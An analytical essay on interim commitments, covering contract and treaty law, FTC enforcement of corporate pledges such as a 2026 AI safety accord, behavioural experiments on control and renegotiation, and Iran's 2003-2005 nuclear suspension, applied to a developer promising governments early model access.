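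In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts. Justice Souter, in the leading opinion, read the contracts as a promise that the government would bear the cost if the law changed, much as an insurer does, rather than a promise that Congress would leave the law alone. Congress was therefore free to pass the 1989 Act, but the government had to compensate the buyers. Souter found it hard to believe that any buyer would have taken on such large debts without this protection, since a change in the rules could have made the buyer insolvent immediately.

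The government relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a contracting party for general laws that happen to prevent it from performing its contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of silk from the US Army lost money because the federal railway administration stopped carrying silk by freight, which delayed his delivery. He could not recover, because a private seller would not have been liable for the government's embargo either. Souter thought the doctrine did not cover the 1989 Act, because a substantial effect of the Act was to release the government from its own bargains. Only some justices joined that part of his opinion, and three others voted against the government for different reasons, so *Winstar* does not settle how far the doctrine extends.

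Compensation came slowly after the companies won on liability. Glendale Federal Bank, one of the three companies, first won about $909 million in damages, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 2004, fifteen years after the Act, the same court upheld a smaller award of about $381 million in reliance damages.

A company that wants the same protection therefore has to show a contract in which the government accepted the risk of a change in the rules, signed by an official with authority to accept that risk. Evidence that the company relied on the old rules is not enough, and ordinary regulation contains no promise by the government to bear that risk.

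### Promises between States

The main rules for agreements between States are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 18, a State that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The State does not have to comply with every term, and it can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did so in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

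Provisional application under Article 25 is a stronger interim commitment. States can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, and those obligations are binding. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a State can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, and it applied the treaty provisionally until 2009 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the former owners of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion for breaches during that period. Russia argued that its own law had barred it from applying the relevant clauses provisionally, but the Dutch courts let the awards stand after a decade of litigation.

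The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, lasted much longer on a provisional basis. Twenty-three countries concluded it in 1947 and expected an International Trade Organization to follow. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it on 1 January 1948 under a protocol that let a country leave on 60 days' notice and required it to follow many of the rules only as far as its existing legislation allowed. The United States, for instance, kept an old law that let it put duties on subsidised imports without showing that they harmed American producers. In 1950 the American government stopped asking Congress to approve the International Trade Organization. Countries continued to apply the GATT provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The commitment lasted even though leaving was easy, perhaps because a country that left would lose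 access to the other members' markets.

Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention, parties can amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment to a treaty with many parties binds only those that accept it, and the others keep the old terms. GATT members reached a similar result in 1979 with separate codes that only some of them signed. The United States agreed to require proof of harm before taxing subsidised imports, but it gave this protection mainly to countries that had accepted the new subsidies code.

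In the 1990s the United States and the European Community wanted to avoid another patchwork in which different countries were bound by different trade agreements. They joined the World Trade Organization, which required members to accept nearly all the new agreements together, and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that kept its existing terms would have lost its GATT rights in the two largest markets. Each government formally consented to the added terms, but most had no realistic option to keep the old ones. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force but has no equivalent rule for commercial pressure.

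Under Article 60, a party to a two-party treaty can invoke the other side's material breach to suspend or end the treaty. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Asking for additional terms is neither. Even preparing to break a treaty may not be enough. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work, and Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river without Hungary's consent. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, five months before the diversion. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water.

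A State can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the same court to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the tests would end after 1974. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held that the announcements bound France, although nobody had given it anything in return or formally accepted its promise. It then dismissed the cases because Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted. The judgments were controversial. France had refused to take part in the proceedings and had never said it was accepting a legal obligation, so the Court had to infer this intention from the announcements and their circumstances.

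The promise turned out to be narrow. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere. The Court had also become more cautious about treating statements as binding. In 1986 one of its chambers declined to treat an interview with Mali's president as binding in a border dispute with Burkina Faso, since the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles, a head of State, head of government or foreign minister can bind the State by a public declaration, even an oral one addressed to the whole world, but whether a declaration is binding depends on its content, the circumstances and the reactions to it.

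### Companies' public pledges

The *Nuclear Tests* rule does not apply to companies. A pledge on a company's website is usually not a contract either, because nobody has given anything in exchange for it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes act anyway under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

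The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, though no law required them to make those promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers and then rewrote its policy to allow this. In a case settled in 2004, the FTC alleged that renting the data was deceptive and that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. The FTC did not object to Gateway Learning changing its policy for future customers. A company can therefore loosen a voluntary promise more safely if it announces the change first and applies it only to what comes afterwards.

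The White House's 2026 accord on AI, under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, has made the FTC's power to punish deception more important. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and names no supervising agency, and concludes that breaking it has no legal consequence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that making the commitments public could let the FTC punish companies that break them. Both positions can be right, because the accord creates no legal duty to hire an auditor, but a company that falsely told customers it had hired one could be liable for deceiving them.

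That liability has limits. Vague promises are difficult to enforce, and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", the word the accord uses. Consumers may never hear of a promise to give officials early access, or it may not affect what they buy. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over the FTC's allegation that it had broken a 2012 order. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its main route to federal court to recover consumers' money.

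State laws can go further. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998 over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, without claiming that the statements had harmed him. California's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in 2002, and Nike later settled it for $1.5 million. Californian voters then limited such private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property. State attorneys general have broader powers, and eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, they allege that the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

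On the same day, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. Curi's source said each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to question senior executives and later send demands to other organisations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, and dates the start of the investigation to the summer. The investigation therefore began before the companies signed the accord on 29 September, so its original purpose cannot have been to enforce the accord.

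When the FTC first confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). No charges appear to have followed by early December. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did, but the agency may also pursue a claim that does not depend on any promise. It can call a practice unfair if the practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

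Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up to oversee AI policy. The administration that negotiated the accord therefore has considerable influence over whether anyone enforces the companies' promises. The Cato Institute worries that officials could impose sanctions with little justification, because the accord does not limit the government's response. This makes a public pledge riskier for a developer than its wording suggests, since it may give the government a case against the developer without giving the developer any legal claim in return.

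### The 30-day promise in court

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is American and has promised the US government 30 days' access. Each side's remedies depend on how the parties made the promise and how it ended.

| What happens | Possible claim | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops a published pledge and announces this in advance | Probably none | None |
| The developer stops giving access but still advertises it to customers | The FTC or a state attorney general against the developer | An order to stop, and perhaps penalties under state law |
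| Both sides sign a Type II agreement, and the developer abandons the talks | The government against the developer | Damages |
| Both sides sign a Type II agreement, and officials refuse to continue without 60 days | The developer against the government | Damages, if the official had authority to sign |
| The developer signs a change to 60 days under improper pressure | The developer against the government | A return to the 30-day terms |
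| A new statute requires 60 days from every developer | The developer against the government, if the government had promised to bear the cost of such a change | Damages, but no exemption from the statute |

A government that had relied on the published pledge might also argue that the pledge is enforceable without consideration. American courts sometimes enforce such a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Officials who had hired testers because of the pledge could try to recover the wasted cost, but they would be unlikely to obtain the models.

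The developer's case is strongest under the signed agreement, because officials who refuse to continue without 60 days and a right to delay release are behaving as Tribune did. Even so, the developer would face obstacles that PharmAthene did not. A federal official without actual authority cannot bind the government, even with a convincing letter. The court that hears most contract claims against the United States awards money and generally cannot order officials to accept 30 days. The developer would also have to prove the amount of its loss, and a month's lead over a competitor is much harder to value than a drug licence with agreed royalties. A federal court might not follow Delaware in allowing less exact proof of damages.

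If the developer agrees to 60 days, its lawyers would first ask what the government gave in return. A promise to continue security warnings it already owed would not be consideration under the rule in *Alaska Packers*, and section 2-209 would probably not help the government, since access for testing is not a sale of goods. New warnings or a faster review would be enough. Whether there was duress depends largely on what officials threatened. A hint that the developer might not win future government contracts is probably lawful bargaining, but a threat to withhold warnings the government had contracted to provide would be closer to *Austin*, especially if the developer had no other way to learn of an imminent theft.

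The American arrangement rests on a voluntary executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and gives developers few grounds to sue. The order's voluntary terms limit what officials can demand under it, but they do not entitle anyone to compensation if Congress or a later president changes them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the government had still not published the detailed framework by 13 October 2026. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it contained anything resembling a binding agreement. A developer's main protection is its freedom to refuse, but this protects it less if officials can respond with other powers, such as the export controls they used in June 2026.

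The position changes again if the 30 days are part of an agreement between two States, for example one in which the developer's government promises an ally early access to new models. The developer's government could refuse the ally's request for 60 days, but it could not end the treaty because of the request, which would not be a material breach. If the developer's government then cut access to ten days, the ally could suspend its own obligations. The ally could go to the International Court of Justice only if both States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The developer could not bring a claim there, because only States can be parties to the Court's cases.

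## Experiments on trust and compliance after terms change

A developer that dislikes new terms can cooperate less without leaving the arrangement or openly breaking it. It can hand over each model on the last permitted day, answer testers' questions slowly and volunteer nothing. A court would struggle to call this a breach. In theory, a purely selfish developer would do this only if it saved it money, but in experiments people often do less for someone who has imposed or worsened terms, even when holding back leaves them worse off. How strongly they react depends on what changed and who gained from it, and at least one famous result looks weaker after replication.

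### Imposing a minimum

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld had Swiss students play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to the other, the principal, who started with nothing. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum transfer or leave the choice free. A selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set one.

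Each agent stated in advance what he or she would give in either case. The experimenters ran the game with three different minimums.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average transfer without it | Average transfer with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 25 | About 12 |
| 10 points | About 23 | About 17.5 |
| 20 points | About 27 | About 25 |

Principals therefore did better on average by not setting a minimum, and most of them chose not to. Most agents who reacted badly said that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. In another version, the rules of the game set the 10-point minimum, and agents gave more than when a principal had chosen it, so they were reacting to the principal's decision and not to the limit itself.

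Whether a minimum benefits principals depends on the mix of agents. Suppose five out of ten agents would freely give 40 points each and the other five would give nothing. A minimum of 10 forces the selfish five to give a total of 50 points, so the principals lose overall only if the generous five each cut their transfers by more than 10. Economists call that cut the hidden cost of control. A higher minimum forces more out of the selfish agents, which helps explain why the 20-point minimum did so little damage.

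Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but these were usually too small to make control much less effective. An earlier draft, *Hidden Costs of Control*, covered three repetitions with 364 participants and described the results as largely in conflict with the original study. The draft also found hidden costs, though mainly small ones, so it differs less from the 2011 paper than that description suggests. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

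The replications also give a reason to discount what people say about control. Participants answered questions about imaginary workplaces much as Falk and Kosfeld's respondents had, but behaved differently in the game. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with 228 participants who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits. People seem readier to punish control when doing so doesn't reduce their earnings. A company also loses nothing by warning that it would resent stricter testing, so officials should give such a warning less weight than what the company did after an earlier change.

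The original experiment suggests that a government that makes 30 days of model access compulsory rather than voluntary may lose the extra help that willing developers give. The replications suggest that the government would usually still benefit overall, because it would gain access to the models of developers that would otherwise have given none.

### Threatening a fine

An imposed minimum prevents people from giving less, while a fine lets them give less but makes them pay for doing so. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Rockenbach tested how the threat of a fine affected 238 students they recruited in a lunch room at the University of Bonn.

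Two anonymous players, an investor and a trustee, each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send some or all of it to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The investor also stated how much to send back, and the trustee then decided how much to return. If an investor sent all 10 units and got 20 back, both ended with 20. The pair played only once, so a selfish trustee would have returned nothing.

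In some pairs the investor could also threaten the trustee with a fine of 4 units for returning less than the amount requested. When sending the money, the investor had to decide whether to make the threat, and the trustee knew the decision.

| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
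| Share of the tripled amount returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

On average, investors who threatened a fine ended with less than the 10 units they would have kept by sending nothing. Investors who waived the fine ended with more, partly because they also sent more, and trustees tend to repay generosity. But after adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that a threat reduced the return by about 4.6 units. The median return among trustees who fell short of the request was zero, so they did not simply deduct the fine from what they would have returned.

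The damage depended heavily on how much the investor asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players with equal payoffs. When investors asked for that or less, the threat of a fine reduced returns from 43 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they asked for more, returns fell from 60 to 22 per cent, and almost half of the trustees facing a fine returned nothing. Only 15 investors waived the fine in this experiment, so the groups are small and the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

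This distinction is useful for interim commitments. A government that threatens a penalty if it doesn't get the 30 days it was promised is asking only for its share. If it uses the same penalty to get 60 days, it resembles the investors who provoked the strongest reaction.

In a second run with 50 pairs, the experimenters showed investors how trustees had responded with and without the threat of a fine, so investors could see that the threat cost them money. Even so, 34 of the 50 threatened a fine, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that investors wanted to punish cheats even at their own expense.

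Sanctions do not usually backfire in this way. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 experimental results on rewards and punishments and found that both increase cooperation on average. Punishment works well, for example, when group members use it against people who take from a common fund without contributing. Fehr and Rockenbach's explanation is that people accept a punishment that protects the group but resent one that enriches whoever imposes it. By that reasoning, a company would more readily accept a penalty from a regulator enforcing the same access terms on every developer than from an agency bargaining for an advantage over that company.

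### What a contract entitles each side to

Falk and Kosfeld's agents and the Bonn trustees had no earlier terms to compare their treatment with. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore consider people who have such terms. In the simplest version of their theory, each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A side that gets less feels aggrieved and reduces the quality of its performance in ways no court can check, which economists call shading.

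Suppose that an arrangement lets the wait before a launch be anything from 30 to 60 days, and that both sides value a day equally. The developer feels entitled to 30 and officials to 60. If they settle on 45, each is 15 days short of what it hoped for. Settling on 35 would please the developer more and officials less, but the two disappointments would still add up to 30 days. If each side shades in proportion to its disappointment, with a factor θ, the total loss is

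θ × (longest wait allowed − shortest wait allowed)

With θ = 0.2, the loss is worth six days, wherever in the range the parties settle. A contract for exactly 30 days avoids this loss because nobody hopes for anything else, but it cannot be adjusted if a new model needs 50 days of testing. Hart and Moore therefore predict a trade-off between rigid terms, which prevent resentment, and flexible terms, which can adapt.

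In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder combined data from their 2011 test of this prediction with new sessions. Altogether, 692 students in Zurich played as buyers or sellers over many rounds, with new partners each round.

1. A buyer who wanted a product worth 140 points chose either a rigid contract with one fixed price or a flexible one with a range of prices up to 140.
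2. Two sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range.
3. The computer revealed the seller's cost. It was 20 points in four cases out of five and 80 otherwise.
4. The buyer set the final price within the limits of the contract. A fixed price was always too low to cover a cost of 80, so rigid contracts then led to no trade.
5. The seller delivered normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and made the product worth 40 points less to the buyer.

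A selfish seller would never deliver low quality, because doing so only loses the seller 5 points. When costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts delivered low quality in 6 per cent of trades, at an average price of 40.7. Sellers with flexible contracts did so in 23 per cent of trades, even though they received a higher average price of 48.7. They apparently compared their price with what the contract would have allowed. Overall, buyers earned more with rigid contracts (78.8 points against 72.1), even though these contracts prevented every high-cost trade.

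### Changing the contract afterwards

In another version of the experiment, the buyer could cancel the contract once the costs were known and set a new price without the seller's agreement. The seller could not refuse to trade but could still choose the quality. This is the closest laboratory parallel to one side changing the terms of an interim commitment.

An agreed price kept its force even when the buyer could change it at any time, and sellers did not feel cheated when no rise came. When costs were low, sellers on rigid contracts delivered low quality in 6 per cent of trades, the same rate as when nobody could revise the terms.

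When costs were high, buyers with rigid contracts had to raise the price or lose the trade, and 80 per cent raised it. Both sides gained, and sellers delivered low quality in 15 per cent of these trades, about the same as under flexible contracts.

In roughly one in twenty low-cost trades, buyers used their power to push the price below the agreed price or range. Sellers responded with low quality 52 per cent of the time under rigid contracts and 55 per cent under flexible ones.

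Cutting the price was a bad deal for most buyers. The rules allowed no price below 35, and the average fixed price was 38.4, so the usual cut could save the buyer only about 3 points. Fehr and colleagues estimate that cuts raised the rate of low quality by 48 percentage points. Because low quality costs a buyer 40 points, a buyer would have needed to cut the price by more than about 19 points to come out ahead on average. The experimenters did not assign the price cuts at random, so sellers might have reacted differently to other cuts, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the kind of buyer who cuts prices.

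In this version, buyers with rigid contracts earned 85.4 points on average, against 80.8 for those with flexible ones. Fehr and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to write simple terms and revise them when necessary than to cover every possibility from the start. For the developer and the government, this favours a fixed 30-day wait, which they extend when a particular model needs it, over a clause letting officials choose any wait up to 60 days. The advantage depends on officials not abusing the power to revise, and the experiment gave buyers little temptation to abuse theirs.

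Fehr and colleagues review other renegotiation experiments with similar results. Bartling and Schmidt let buyers ask for a different delivery time after signing a contract, and sellers could ask for more money in return. Sellers demanded much less, and buyers rejected a given demand more often, than in the same bargaining position without a prior contract. Both sides evidently used the old price to judge what increase was fair. In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, buyers often did not try to force down an agreed price, apparently because they expected many sellers to refuse a lower one even at a cost to themselves.

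### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fehr and colleagues also tested something close to a voluntary commitment. Buyers who chose a flexible contract could make a non-binding announcement of what they planned to pay if costs were low and if they were high. When costs were low, sellers delivered low quality in 12 per cent of flexible trades, down from 23 per cent when buyers could not make announcements. When costs were high, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance. Buyers also chose flexible contracts 70 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent. Flexible contracts still produced low quality more often than rigid ones.

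Buyers gained little from announcing high prices. They either kept their word, which was expensive, or paid less than announced, after which sellers delivered low quality much more often. Nearly half of the buyers with flexible contracts announced nothing, and they did about as well as those who announced low prices. Fehr and colleagues suggest that sellers took silence to mean the buyer didn't plan to pay much. A pledge can therefore harm its maker by raising what others feel entitled to. A developer that promises 60 days and gives 45 may annoy officials more than one that promises 30 and gives 30.

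Conversation may help more than formal announcements. In an experiment by Brandts, Charness and Ellman, pairs who could write freely to each other throughout the trade had far fewer conflicts, and flexible contracts clearly did better than rigid ones. There was no auction, so each buyer dealt with one seller from the start. This setup resembles a developer's relationship with its own government more closely than the competitive market in Zurich does.

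*The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments comparing binding contracts, which constrained a partner to cooperate, with non-binding ones, which left the partner free to choose. Binding contracts produced a lot of cooperation, but participants attributed this to the contract, and trust dropped sharply when the experimenters removed it. Participants who had used non-binding contracts were more likely to attribute cooperation to their partner's character, which gave them a better basis for trust.

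If a developer keeps an unenforceable promise of access for two years, officials gain some evidence of its goodwill. If a statute had required the same access, they would have learned mainly that the statute worked. This difference matters if parliament might later repeal the law or let it expire, but much less if the rule is permanent, because the government then needs the developer's compliance more than its goodwill.

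### When a new term is withdrawn

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied how people outside the laboratory respond when a new term is introduced and then removed. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The contract with parents said that the centres closed at four o'clock, but not what would happen if a parent collected a child late. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

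More parents came late after the fine began, and lateness eventually settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres withdrew the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high until the study ended. Parents were already supposed to arrive on time, so the fine only added a penalty to an existing duty.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing their child's place, until a small fine showed them that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have felt that keeping teachers waiting was an imposition, until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Either way, removing the fine would not restore the old situation, because parents had learned how little the teachers would do or had stopped feeling guilty.

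The size of the fine probably mattered too. An Israeli parking fine was then 75 shekels and a babysitter charged 15 to 20 an hour, so the fine for lateness was small by comparison. A fine of several hundred shekels might well have worked. The study also covers only ten centres in one city and four weeks after the fine ended, which is too little to show that the damage was permanent. Still, it gives reason for caution about small penalties in interim commitments. If officials charge a developer a modest fee for each missed deadline and later abolish the fee, the developer may continue to regard the deadline as optional.

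### Consent, explanation and timing

Most of these experiments concern changes that one side made alone, but the reactions differed widely.

| Change | Who gained | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Principal imposes a minimum (Falk and Kosfeld; Ziegelmeyer and colleagues) | Principal | Willing agents gave less, but usually not enough to defeat the purpose |
| Investor threatens a fine (Fehr and Rockenbach) | Investor, by intention | Trustees returned less, mainly when the investor asked for more than an equal split |
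| Buyer raises the price so that trade can happen (Fehr and colleagues) | Both | 15% low quality, about the same as under a flexible contract |
| Buyer cuts the agreed price (Fehr and colleagues) | Buyer, by intention | More than 50% low quality |
| Day-care centres fine late parents (Gneezy and Rustichini) | Centres, by intention | Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended |

Sellers in Zurich tolerated a change made without their consent as long as it left them no worse off. This is some evidence against the view that consent matters most, but the effect of consent alone is still unknown because none of these experiments compared the same change with and without the other side's agreement. Bartling and Schmidt's experiment involved real negotiation, but it compared bargaining with a contract to bargaining without one.

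The evidence about explanations is better. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Greenberg studied three plants of an American manufacturer that had lost some large contracts. The company temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent at two of them. At one, managers held a long meeting where they explained the reasons in detail, expressed regret and answered questions. At the other, they announced the cut briefly and gave little explanation. Theft rose at both plants compared with the third, where pay had not changed, but it rose less where managers had explained the cut in detail. Theft fell when full pay returned.

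Each treatment was tested at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could have contributed to the result. Still, the workers' recovery contrasts with the parents' continued lateness in Haifa. The workers knew that the cut was temporary. The day-care centres gave no reason when they withdrew the fine, so parents could not tell whether the old expectations applied again. A government that asks for 60 days during an emergency would do well to state the reason and the end date.

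The timing of a change determines what the other side can do about it. In Zurich, buyers changed the price before sellers chose the quality, so an angry seller could retaliate at once. If a government raises its demands after a developer has delivered a model, the developer can't retaliate over that model, but it can over the next one. Some people refuse to give way after they have invested, when theory predicts they are weakest. According to Fehr and colleagues, Iyer and Schoar tried to hold up wholesalers of custom-made pens by demanding lower prices, and many refused even though they lost a valuable sale.

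### Students, firms and states

Students playing for small sums may not behave like companies or governments. The Zurich participants earned about 50 Swiss francs for two hours, and the average investor in Bonn took home just over 4 euros. A seller may willingly spend the equivalent of a third of a franc to punish a greedy buyer, but a company with billions at stake has shareholders, lawyers and competitors to consider. The flat-fee version of Falk and Kosfeld's game supports this objection, because resentful participants did more damage when acting on their resentment was free than when it cost them money.

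Both experiments also kept players anonymous and prevented them from building a relationship. This separates resentment from strategic calculation, but real parties have both motives. In a continuing relationship, a developer whose terms are tightened may hold back to discourage the next demand, as the repeated-game models predict, and so might retaliate more than the students did. Real developers can also leave, whereas the Zurich sellers could only lower quality.

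Some findings have support from workplaces and businesses. The studies of pen wholesalers and Greenberg's workers involved real traders and employees. For *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired people to catalogue books in a university library, after advertising a wage of about 15 euros an hour. Workers who learned on arrival that they would get only 10 euros an hour catalogued over 20 per cent fewer books, while workers who unexpectedly got 20 euros did not catalogue significantly more. Mas likewise found that police in New Jersey made fewer arrests after arbitrators rejected their pay claims.

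The evidence best supports the claim that people do less when someone worsens terms they had reason to expect. It is much weaker for the claim that control or penalties do more harm than good overall, because the replications of Falk and Kosfeld's game and the wider research on punishment count against it. None of the experiments involved bargaining between governments.

Even the workplace studies mostly measure individuals, and an organisation may react differently. A chief executive who resents a 60-day wait may still order full cooperation because the company needs the government's goodwill. But engineers run the tests, and those who think the new terms are unfair can answer questions late or leave out useful details, with far less to lose than the company. In Zurich, the person who delivered low quality paid for it personally. Inside a company, the people best placed to shade may lose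 almost nothing by it, so the company could shade more than its interests would justify.

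## Interim nuclear agreements under added demands

Unlike laboratory games, interim nuclear agreements provide evidence of how governments behave, and inspectors recorded much of what followed. One of the most detailed records covers Iran's voluntary suspension of parts of its nuclear programme between 2003 and 2005, while Britain, France and Germany (the E3) tried to negotiate a permanent settlement. The scope of the suspension changed several times, not always by agreement, and each side accused the other of breaking the deal.

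Most of the arguments were about which stages of uranium production Iran had agreed to stop. Mills extract a concentrate called yellowcake from uranium ore. Conversion plants turn it into uranium tetrafluoride and then into uranium hexafluoride, or UF6, the gas that centrifuges use. Centrifuges enrich the uranium by spinning the gas to raise the proportion of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while nuclear weapons need about 90 per cent. A country that only switches off its centrifuges can keep building more of them and stockpiling gas, and will then enrich much faster once the suspension ends.

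### Tehran, October 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Over the following year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found that Iran had concealed experiments and uranium imports. The United States wanted the IAEA's board of governors to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The E3 doubted that the Council would act credibly if the board was divided, so they offered Iran a way to avoid being reported.

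On 21 October 2003, Iran agreed to voluntarily suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA", according to the joint statement reprinted in the British parliamentary Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tehran Declaration* (2003). Iran said it did no reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. It also agreed to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to follow it before ratification. The European ministers recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said the IAEA board should be able to resolve the immediate situation if Iran did all this. They also offered the prospect of easier access to technology once their concerns were fully resolved.

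No one had settled what Iran's suspension covered. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office later pointed out in a memorandum to Parliament that Iran had not explicitly agreed to suspend "enrichment-related" activities, the broader phrase the IAEA's board had used in September.

On 10 November Iran told the IAEA that the suspension had begun. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) lists three undertakings in that message: to stop all activities at Natanz, produce no feed material for enrichment and import nothing related to enrichment. Iran shut down the centrifuges at Natanz that month. The board welcomed the decision and did not report Iran to the Security Council, although the IAEA's director general had just told the board that Iran had repeatedly broken its legal obligations.

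Iran's written definition, sent on 29 December, was narrower. Iran said it would not operate, test or install centrifuges at Natanz or put nuclear material into them. It also said it did not intend to sign new contracts for centrifuges, which left existing contracts in force. It said that no feed material was being produced in Iran, but did not promise to refrain from producing it in the future. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office thought the definition inadequate, mainly because Iran could still make centrifuge parts.

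### Brussels, February 2004

After further talks in Brussels, Iran agreed in February 2004 to an added term in exchange for a promise from the E3. Iran would stop assembling and testing centrifuges and stop making their parts "to the furthest extent possible". If it could not halt an existing contract, it would store the parts under IAEA seal. In return, the E3 would "work actively" for the board to recognise Iran's efforts at its June meeting, so that the director general would afterwards report on Iran only when he thought it necessary. Iran later quoted this promise in a letter included in the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005).

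Iran only partly carried out its February 2004 commitment to stop making centrifuge parts. In March it told the IAEA that three private companies would continue to make them because of contract disputes. The February wording arguably allowed this, but it did little to build confidence. In June John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, told Congress that the United States had never believed Iran had stopped making parts, according to Dawn's *Iran to resume making centrifuge parts* (2004).

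A second dispute began in late April, when Iran announced that it would test the UF6 production line at its conversion plant in Esfahan. The IAEA replied that, given the amount of nuclear material involved, the test would amount to producing feed for enrichment. Iran answered that it had never pledged not to produce feed. It went ahead with the test and by June had made 40 to 45 kilograms of UF6, a tiny amount for a plant designed to process 200 tonnes of uranium a year.

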